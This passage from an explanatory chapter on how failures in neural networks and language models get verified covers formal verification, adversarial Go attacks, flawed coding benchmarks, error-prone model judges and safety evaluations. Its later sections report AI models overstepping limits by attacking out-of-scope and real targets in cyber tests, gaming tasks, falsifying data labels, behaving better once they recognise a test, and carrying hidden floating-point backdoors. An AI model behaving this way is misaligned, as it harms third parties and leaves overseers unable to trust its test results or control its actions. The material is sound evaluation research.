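To report a guaranteed failure in a neural network, someone first has to write down a property that its outputs must have. A network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples, and reading the weights doesn't show what the network is supposed to do. The curl maintainers, by contrast, could settle most disputes about a bug by reading the code and its documentation.

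Once someone has written the property, a neural network is unusually convenient to test. A forward pass, which computes the output for one input, takes a fixed number of steps in a standard network, so it can't run forever. An input that makes the network violate the property is called a counterexample, and anyone can confirm one by running the network on it and checking the output against the property.

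### A network with two neurons

The following tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

```
y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)
```

If x is at most 0.5, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x. If x is larger, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The outputs therefore range from 0 to 0.5.

An interval analysis gets a much wider range. It bounds the first ReLU between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, then treats the two as independent, so it allows y to be as large as 1 − 0 = 1. If the property is "y is at most 0.6", the analysis raises a false alarm, because y = 1 would require x to be 1 in the first ReLU and at most 0.5 in the second.

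The property "y is at most 0.4" really does fail. For x = 0.45, the forward pass gives ReLU(0.45) − ReLU(−0.05) = 0.45 − 0 = 0.45. An incorrectness triple, in which every state in the result must be reachable, can cover many such failures at once:

```
[0 ≤ x ≤ 1]
y := ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)
[ok: 0.4 < y ≤ 0.5 and x = y]
```

We can check this by taking any state in the result, where x and y both equal some v with 0.4 < v ≤ 0.5, and starting the program with x = v. Since v − 0.5 is not positive, the second ReLU is 0 and the program sets y to v, as required. The result needs the condition x = y because the program keeps its input. Without this condition, the result would include the state x = 0.1, y = 0.45, which the program can't reach. If only the output counted as the final state, the result could be 0.4 < y ≤ 0.5.

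### Searching for counterexamples

Real networks have many more inputs. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. A common property for image classifiers is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one. With so many inputs, random changes to the given image may never produce a counterexample.

A gradient attack computes how fast the network's output moves towards a violation as each input number increases. It then changes all the inputs slightly in the most promising direction, and repeats. If a step leaves the allowed region, the attack returns to the nearest allowed point, a method known as projected gradient descent.

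In the two-neuron network, an attack on "y is at most 0.4" might start at x = 0.2, where the slope is 1. In steps of 0.1, it would reach x = 0.5 and find the violation y = 0.5. But if the property also allowed negative inputs, an attack that started at x = −0.2, where the slope is 0, would never move. Attacks usually try several starting points for this reason, but they can still miss violations. They can't report a false violation as long as a forward pass confirms each result.

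An exact solver looks at every case instead. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so fixing that choice for every ReLU turns the network into a linear formula, much as fixing the outcome of every `if` gives symbolic execution a single path. For the two-neuron network there are two cases to consider:

- If x is at most 0.5, then y = x, and y exceeds 0.4 whenever x does.
- If x is above 0.5, then y = 0.5, which always exceeds 0.4.

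The same two cases prove that y never exceeds 0.6. An exact search through a network's cases always ends with either a counterexample or a proof that there is none, while a search for errors in an arbitrary program might not end.

The difficulty is the number of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test problem called ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and only 300 neurons, but each ReLU can be active or inactive, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them.

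Most modern tools therefore use branch and bound. They compute an over-approximation of the outputs, and if it isn't precise enough to prove the property, they split the problem in two and try again on each half. They also keep linear formulas in terms of the inputs, so they don't treat the two ReLUs as independent. Many combinations never need separate treatment. Even so, one of the strongest tools, α,β-CROWN, reached the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems. For those images it found neither a counterexample nor a proof.

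### How the competition checks counterexamples

Every tool in the verification competition gets the same networks, properties and time limits. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

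Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples because computers round numbers, but a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem. For the two-neuron network, the property "if x is between 0 and 0.4, then y is at most 0.4" is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 0.40005 would count as an allowed input and produce a false counterexample. One tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and both could receive credit.

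In 2026 the organisers required every input to meet the specification exactly. They ignored the tool's reported output and recomputed it with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If the recomputed output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample against tools that claimed a proof.

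These are the results of five of the 13 tools on the main track, which had 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Incorrect, or no counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then tries a quick proof without splitting. It found 85% as many violations as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 27% as many properties. At least on these problems, finding violations therefore seems to require much simpler methods than ruling them out. The comparison leaves out violations that no tool found, and gradient attacks may be bad at finding those. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples designed to be difficult for gradient attacks to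 find.

Agate's result shows why the organisers rerun every counterexample. A last-minute bug in the code that wrote out the tool's counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate scored 0.

Vibecheck came second. Two researchers had Claude Code write it over two months. A forward pass through the network is enough to check a counterexample, so accepting one doesn't require trusting Vibecheck's code. But its 1,947 proofs depend on the tool being correct, unless another tool confirms them. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

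SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones and records the range of the outputs. This range is an under-approximation, so finding no violation in it doesn't prove that the property holds, but SobolBox may report that it does. For the two-neuron network, the samples 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would suggest that y never exceeds 0.3. The tool's developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. SobolBox's small number of incorrect results is encouraging, but the organisers can detect a false claim of safety only if they know the answer or someone finds a counterexample.

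### Inputs that may not exist

A counterexample can be valid under the competition's rules and still have no practical meaning. Almost a third of the main track's problems come from safeNLP, a benchmark about small networks that sort sentences into two classes. Some of the sentences ask a chatbot whether it is human, and others ask for medical advice.

Another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is a point in 30-dimensional space. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box containing the points for various rephrasings of it. The property requires the small network to put every point in the box in the same class.

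The box over-approximates the inputs that matter, so the search can find a real failure at a point that no sentence produces. The RacerD theorem similarly covered real races in a program that might do more than the original. In both cases, the value of a report depends on how closely the over-approximation matches what can really happen. To check a failure here, a user could look for a sentence that produces it, but the forward pass alone doesn't provide one.

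ACAS Xu has a similar gap. A counterexample is a set of five numbers, describing the state of two aircraft, for which the network gives advice that the property forbids. It doesn't show that two aircraft could reach that state. As with a latent error in Pulse-X, whether the failure can occur in practice depends on which inputs the rest of the system can produce.

### When the arithmetic differs

Verifiers normally treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, in a format called floating point. In single precision, with 32 bits per number, the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 2²⁴ is 2. Consider a network that computes

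```
y = (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴
```

With real numbers, x = 1 gives y = 1. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so y = 0. A proof that y is at least 0.5 when x = 1 would be correct for the formula but false for the deployed network. Likewise, x = 1 would be a counterexample to "y is at most 0.5" for the formula, but a false positive for the deployed network.

The order of operations also affects the result, so higher precision doesn't solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

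They used this to hide backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A few added neurons detect the precision or the order of addition and make the network give wrong answers in a chosen environment. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed at least some of the backdoors.

The experiment shows that a valid proof about the formula can guarantee almost nothing about the network that people use. It doesn't show how often ordinary networks have this problem, because an attacker designed the ones tested.

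The true-positive guarantee is easier to repair. If a search runs the deployed network itself, on the hardware and software used in deployment, then any violation it finds has actually occurred. Szász and colleagues similarly consider a search for adversarial examples valid for the deployed network only if it uses the network's actual implementation. If the order of operations varies between runs, the same input may fail only occasionally, as with a data race. The competition's check confirms a failure only in one version of ONNX Runtime on one type of machine.

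Another approach is to verify the code that carries out the network's calculations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 tasks of this kind. Without models of the mathematical library functions, the verifier CBMC correctly reported 305 violations and falsely reported another 121. With models from musl, a standard C library, the false reports fell to 25 and the correct ones to 279. Pulse-X's false alarms also came from library code that was unavailable to it, so this problem isn't specific to neural networks.

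### Describing many failures at once

A single counterexample may be a rare exception or one of many. To find out which, researchers study the preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given kind of output. For the two-neuron network, the preimage of "y is above 0.4" is every x above 0.4. An under-approximation of the preimage can serve as the presumption of a backward under-approximate triple, the kind used in Pulse Infinite's divergence proofs.

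Computing a preimage exactly is generally infeasible. According to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the problem is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, present a tool called PREMAP2 that approximates it. Its method works as follows on the two-neuron network:

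1. Replace the second ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the line x/2 will do.
2. Subtract the line from x to get a lower bound on the output, y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2.
3. Find where the bound alone guarantees a failure. Since x/2 is above 0.4 when x is above 0.8, every input from there up to 1 is a failure. This is a third of the preimage.
4. Split the inputs at 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. In the lower half y is exactly x, so the inputs above 0.4 fail. In the upper half y is exactly 0.5, so every input fails.
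5. Combine the two halves, which now cover the whole preimage.

The bound in step 2 approximates the network, but it can err only by excluding inputs, so every input in the final set belongs there. The process can stop at any time, and stopping early only leaves the set smaller.

Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on networks that control aircraft and other systems, looking for the inputs that lead to a selected action (the action's preimage). On a collision-avoidance network, it covered about 96% of the preimage in 0.80 seconds, while the previous version took 3.85 seconds to cover 91%. On the hardest of the five controllers, it covered only 47% in nearly ten minutes. These percentages are estimates from random samples, but every input in the computed set is guaranteed to lead to the selected action, at least in exact arithmetic.

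The tool also looked for patterns of stickers and other patches that hide part of a traffic sign without changing the network's answer. On a convolutional network, a type often used for images, it reached its target of 90% coverage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the previous version. The sets it finds contain inputs on which the network behaves well, so they are partial proofs of correctness. The same calculation describes failures if the user asks for a forbidden output instead.

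### Controllers in a simulator

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The property being checked therefore has to cover the whole run, because a wrong output may be harmless if the controller corrects it a moment later, and a series of reasonable outputs may still end in a crash.

Engineers can write such properties in signal temporal logic, which describes how measurements change over time. A formula can require that a condition always holds during a period, or that it eventually holds. Each formula also has a score for every run, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it (*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, 2018).

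The search for a violating run is called falsification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) includes a driving example that uses a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and each simulation lasts 50 seconds. The search can choose how the driver uses the throttle and brake throughout the run. The property is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds, which gives the score

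```
score = the smallest value of 120 − speed(t),
        for t from 0 to 20 seconds
```

Suppose the first attempt reaches a top speed of 100 in the first 20 seconds, for a score of 20. If pressing the throttle harder raises the top speed to 117, the score falls to 3. This is not yet a violation, but the lower score means the search is getting closer to one. If a third attempt reaches 123, its score is −3, and its throttle and brake settings are the counterexample.

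The score can also fail to guide the search. Changing the throttle after 30 seconds doesn't affect it, because it depends only on the first 20. With more complicated formulas, the smallest value can jump from one condition to another, so the score may not have a useful gradient. Falsification tools therefore often use search methods that don't need gradients.

The method would be the same if the transmission in this example were a neural network, because the search needs only the inputs and the resulting run. The 2018 study uses the same kind of score for simulated vehicles with learned components.

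Anyone with the simulator can replay the run and see the speed reach 123, but the bug is guaranteed to exist only in the simulator. If the real car is 3% slower than the simulated one, it reaches only about 119 with the same settings, and the report is a false positive for the real car. If the real car is 3% faster, a run that reached a harmless 117 in the simulator would break the limit on the road, and the search would have missed it. Only a test on a real car could show which is the case, and such tests are often expensive or dangerous.

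Reachability analysis can find whole sets of starting states instead of single runs. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes sets of states from which a system with a neural controller is certain to reach a given target. One of its methods starts with a box that is too large and shrinks it towards its centre until an over-approximation of the system's future states confirms that every state in the box reaches the target. If the target is a collision, every state in the box is certain to lead to a collision in the mathematical model. Whether the real vehicle would also collide depends, as before, on how accurate the model is.

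### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A simulator of the board game Go matches the real game exactly, because the rules define the game completely. This makes Go a good setting for testing whether people can remove a network's failures after finding them. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines for each move.

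Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary played only legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond. They wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, since such an adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness. They didn't count a loss to a stronger player as a failure.

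The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids passing when a pass could still affect the outcome, and the trick stopped working.

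They then trained another adversary against the protected program. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo did not predict. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough for superhuman play. Human experts could learn the attack and beat KataGo with it.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the second weakness through training, because no single line of code was responsible for it. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games started from positions that contained such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that the resulting program never lost to the original cyclic adversary, but they also trained new adversaries that beat it.

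They also tried a more thorough defence, starting from the older network. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The following table gives the results of new attacks on the defended programs:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with rings, December 2023 | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones at a time | 512 | 91% |
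| Positions with rings, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | The ninth round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | A newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The attack in the first row, which didn't involve rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which a rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing. The other three were variations on the cyclic attack. To a human player, these variations differ little and are no harder to deal with, but KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger.

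New attacks also took fairly little computing. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to see whether the convolutional design caused the weakness, but cyclic attacks beat that version too.

The rule about passing changed the code, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that the later adversary didn't win a single game with the old trick. Training on failures only adjusted the weights, which fixed the failures used in training but not the weakness behind them. In ordinary software, a missing null check is usually a local problem, and adding the check handles every input that reaches that line, but a network often has no equivalent place to make the repair.

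The defences helped somewhat. Attacks on the trained programs generally worked less well when KataGo used more search, and nine rounds of training made it harder to beat at high visit counts. KataGo's developer had devoted well under 1% of practice games to the dangerous positions, so a larger effort might do better. The newest network tested is from May 2024, and later versions may be stronger. But Go should be one of the easier cases, since it has exact rules, a limited choice of moves and programs that already play far above human level.

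Networks might generalise better when trained on whole regions of failures than on individual examples. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* proposes this for networks that certify a controller's safety, using approximate preimages to find the unsafe regions during training. This would be much harder for Go, because the failures are spread over long sequences of moves and nobody has a compact description of the positions that lead to them.

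## Language models: when a failure counts as real

Someone who reports that a language model has failed usually can't rely on exact rules, as in Go, or on getting the same output every time, as a network normally gives in a fixed environment. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it uses those probabilities to pick one at random, so a prompt that produces a good answer now may produce a bad one a minute later. People also write most specifications for language models in prose, such as "do not help with fraud" or "stay within the scope of the task", and a forward pass can't check these the way it can check a formal property.

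A report can still come with something like a true-positive guarantee, but only if it meets four conditions:

- The specification is fixed. Someone wrote down what the model must or must not do before seeing the output, and other readers would understand it the same way.
- The judgement is checkable. Anyone can compare the output with the specification and reach the same verdict, without trusting whoever reported the failure.
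- The witness is repeatable. The report gives the model version, prompt, settings and tools, so others can run the model again and see the failure at about the reported rate.
- The test setting represents deployment. The model had roughly the instructions, tools and safeguards that it has when people use it.

No theorem establishes these conditions for a language model, so people have to argue for each of them from evidence.

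### Tests that reject correct code

An automatic test looks like the best way to meet the first two conditions, because it gives everyone the same verdict. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, relies on such tests. Each problem comes from an open-source Python project whose developers have already fixed the issue. The model receives the issue description and the old code, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

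OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had flaws that could make a correct solution fail.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests depended on details of the solution that the description didn't require. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three separate issues. Its description covers only one, but the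 tests cover all three.

When tests are stricter than the written problem description, they act as a second specification. A report that the code fails such a test is true, and anyone can reproduce the failure, but the conclusion that the model couldn't solve the problem it was given is a false positive.

The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16% of it, which is a lot when the best models differ by a few points.

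The audit also cast doubt on the passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's later history. Models can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found in July 2026 that every model it tested for this kind of cheating attempted it.

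### Judges that raise false alarms

Many specifications can't be turned into tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model runs into a barrier, such as an error denying it access, and fails if it looks for another way to finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 19%. OpenAI objects that the model violates the "spirit" of the restriction. No simple program can check for such a violation, and some users might call the same behaviour resourceful.

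Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge the outputs. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, to an attack meant to make them give harmful answers. Human reviewers decided that the attack had succeeded in 48 cases. The results for four of the evaluators were as follows, with the last column worked out from the other two:

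| Evaluator | Successes missed | Responses wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 78% |

Lexical matching is a programmatic check for particular wording, and the other three evaluators are models. The programmatic check is perfectly repeatable, but two of the three models were more often right when they flagged a response. Wording is easy to check but is a poor substitute for what the researchers wanted to know. Of all eight evaluators, a model that used written criteria and answered yes or no came closest to the human reviewers.

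An accurate failure rate doesn't imply accurate reports. In the last row of the table, OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 responses, or 5.6%, close to the human figure of 4.6%. But only 13 of the 58 were real failures. The overall rate is close to the human one because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored each response from 1 to 5. The same scores gave an attack success rate of 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success, and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

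When real failures are rare, even a fairly good judge produces mostly false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), human reviewers checked a model judge by rating 500 responses without seeing its verdicts. The judge missed only 3 unsafe responses, but the reviewers considered 43 of the 226 responses it flagged to be safe. It therefore wrongly flagged about 14% of the 314 safe responses.

If the same judge examined 100,000 responses, of which 100 were unsafe, these error rates would lead it to flag about 98 of the unsafe responses and nearly 13,700 safe ones. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be real. That share would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, because the judge's mistakes came from reacting to sensitive topics, which most conversations don't involve. Still, a judge's flag is better treated as a possible failure, like the files that SAGE reran before it reported a crash.

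When a language model reports a bug in code, Mizzle can leave the final verdict to a proof checker. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" that would allow the same for a model's own output, so a person usually makes the final check by reading it. That person can also be wrong, but someone else can read the same output and criteria.

### What repeated runs can show

Suppose a reviewer has confirmed one failure. If the prompt and settings stay the same, the model has some probability p of failing on each run. The confirmed failure shows that p is greater than zero, but almost nothing about how large it is.

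The probability of seeing the failure at least once in n independent runs is

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

because each run avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all n runs have to avoid it for the failure not to appear. If p is 1%, someone who repeats the prompt 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing the failure, and 100 repetitions raise the chance to 63%. A developer who tries the prompt a few times and gets good answers hasn't refuted the report. The rare `length` bug in Saturn had the same problem, though there a proof could settle the matter.

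Saving the random choices can make a run repeatable, but only if the hardware also does its arithmetic in the same order. Otherwise the witness consists of the saved output, which shows what happened once, and a failure rate that others can check by running the model many times.

The formula also gives a limit on what clean results can show. If p were 1%, the probability of no failures in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower for any larger p. So 300 independent trials with no failures give a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 1%. At a rate just under that bound, a model used a million times a day would still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

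The bound applies only to the distribution of inputs that the trials came from. For example, the system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulated research task, run by the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). A test with 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of missing the behaviour. Apollo then changed the prompt to explain what harm inaccurate data would do, and found no false labels in 20,000 runs. That puts the upper bound for the second prompt at about 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate measured with the first.

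An average over many situations can also fail to show which ones cause the failures. Another company, Gray Swan, tested whether instructions planted in outside content could redirect Astra towards harmful actions. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, each attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time. But the average would be the same if the attack always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest. A developer would want to know which is true, since a failure that happens every time is much easier to reproduce and investigate.

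The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. An attacker who tries 100 variations of a prompt then has a 63% chance of getting at least one flag, and may report it as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checks model judges against 6,442 human-reviewed responses, finds that standard judges significantly overestimate how often attacks succeed. It also warns that one attack may appear better than another only because it exploits the judge's false positives. Checking each failure separately therefore becomes more important as people search harder for failures.

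### Attacks in a simulation

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra at least partly meet the first three conditions, but it is much less clear whether they meet the fourth. AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside the cybersecurity challenges it was given. The challenges were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool and website, so no real system was at risk.

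According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI published these figures on 28 September. OpenAI's system card, released earlier that month, gives separate counts from AISI's testing that can't be compared directly with the 29.2%.

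Those counts show the effect of the specification. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 60 runs violated what AISI intended, but a defender of the model could say that nobody had written the rule down. The other 2 are rarer but stronger evidence of failure, because that defence isn't available for them. At a rate of 0.4%, a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour about two times out of three.

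Even so, there are good reasons not to count the result as a failure of OpenAI's product. AISI tested Astra without the cyber classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. In many runs it first requested approval, and an automatic message told it to rely on its own judgement, which a generous reader might take as consent. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the tests would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

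But similar behaviour has already occurred outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access during a cyber evaluation so they could download tools. AISI later found 19 cases, across 10 of 122 runs, in which an agent had acted outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, though as far as AISI knows they did no harm.

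This incident doesn't settle the matter for Astra, which wasn't involved. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. The specification was again open to some dispute. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, while AISI intended the limit to be the whole simulated range. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

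But the incident weakens the argument that a model would behave this way only when it was sure nothing was real. OpenAI's system card also reports that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that attacks only targets it classifies as fake is still dangerous if it sometimes misclassifies real ones.

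AISI's finding is probably best described as a real failure of the model and, in the deployed system, something like one of Pulse-X's latent errors. The failure would do harm only if someone gave the model a similar task and the classifiers and monitoring didn't stop it. AISI considers it "possible" that the model would attempt the behaviour outside a simulation, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

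A test's setting also limits what it can show about people's defences. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of part of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many ways the network differed from a real one. It had no security staff responding to the attack, no cloud services and no real users, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The break-ins on that network were real, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review its design, cautioned that they don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

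### When a model recognises the test

Capability tests have one advantage over tests of behaviour, because a model trying to break into a network has little reason to do worse when it knows the network is fake. In a test of behaviour, a model may behave well because it has noticed the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. AISI considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than what it can do.

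Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 1%. If it recognises all of them, researchers will find no failures however many runs they do. Their upper bound on the failure rate will keep shrinking and will be correct for tests, but it won't apply to deployment.

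Evaluation awareness undermines a failure less than a pass. If the model misbehaves in a test, p is above zero in that setting, whether or not the model recognised the test. A pass depends on an inference from the runs researchers saw to those they didn't, and evaluation awareness undermines that inference. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it believes the situation is fake, which is the concern about AISI's simulations. That model still failed in the test, but its failure may also be weak evidence about deployment.

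When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum included a statement in the model's written reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Researchers can only count the cases in which the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. OpenAI also found that Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, so removing the samples that mention a test may still leave some in which the model suspected one.

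A perfect score can therefore be hard to interpret. After the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to cheat on very difficult problems. GPT-5.6 Sol substantially attacked the bait 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The news site Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, did not find such drops to nearly zero encouraging. OpenAI replies in effect that it didn't train the model on tests of this kind, but it accepts that a score of zero doesn't show that the model would respect every limit in the real world.

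Making tests look more like deployment can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. When a judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

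In this simulation, a monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Excluding cases in which either model mentioned a test made little difference to the comparison. This is better evidence than a perfect score on an artificial test, because the tasks were real and the method still found failures. But the monitoring model can be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that its employees' coding tasks differ from what outside users ask for.

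## Failure finding or proof of absence

Even careful tests can miss failures, so some researchers think the most powerful AI systems should need something closer to a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this position. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

### A verifier between the AI and the world

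The proposal adds three components to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that an output, or the AI as a whole, satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

Suppose an AI plans the flow of electricity through a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and the world model allows the actual flow to differ from the plan by up to 15. The verifier can approve a plan for 80 megawatts, because the flow can't exceed 95. It has to reject a plan for 90, although the flow might well have stayed below 100. Nobody needs to understand how the AI made the plan. But if the flow can really differ by 25, the approved plan could overload the line.

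Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing finds real failures, but they object that testers can miss serious ones and that an attacker may be better at finding them. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and put whitebox fuzzing, the method behind SAGE, at level 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier also calculates how much of the state space it hasn't covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and this bound is certain to hold in the world model.

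### Dickson's objections and the replies

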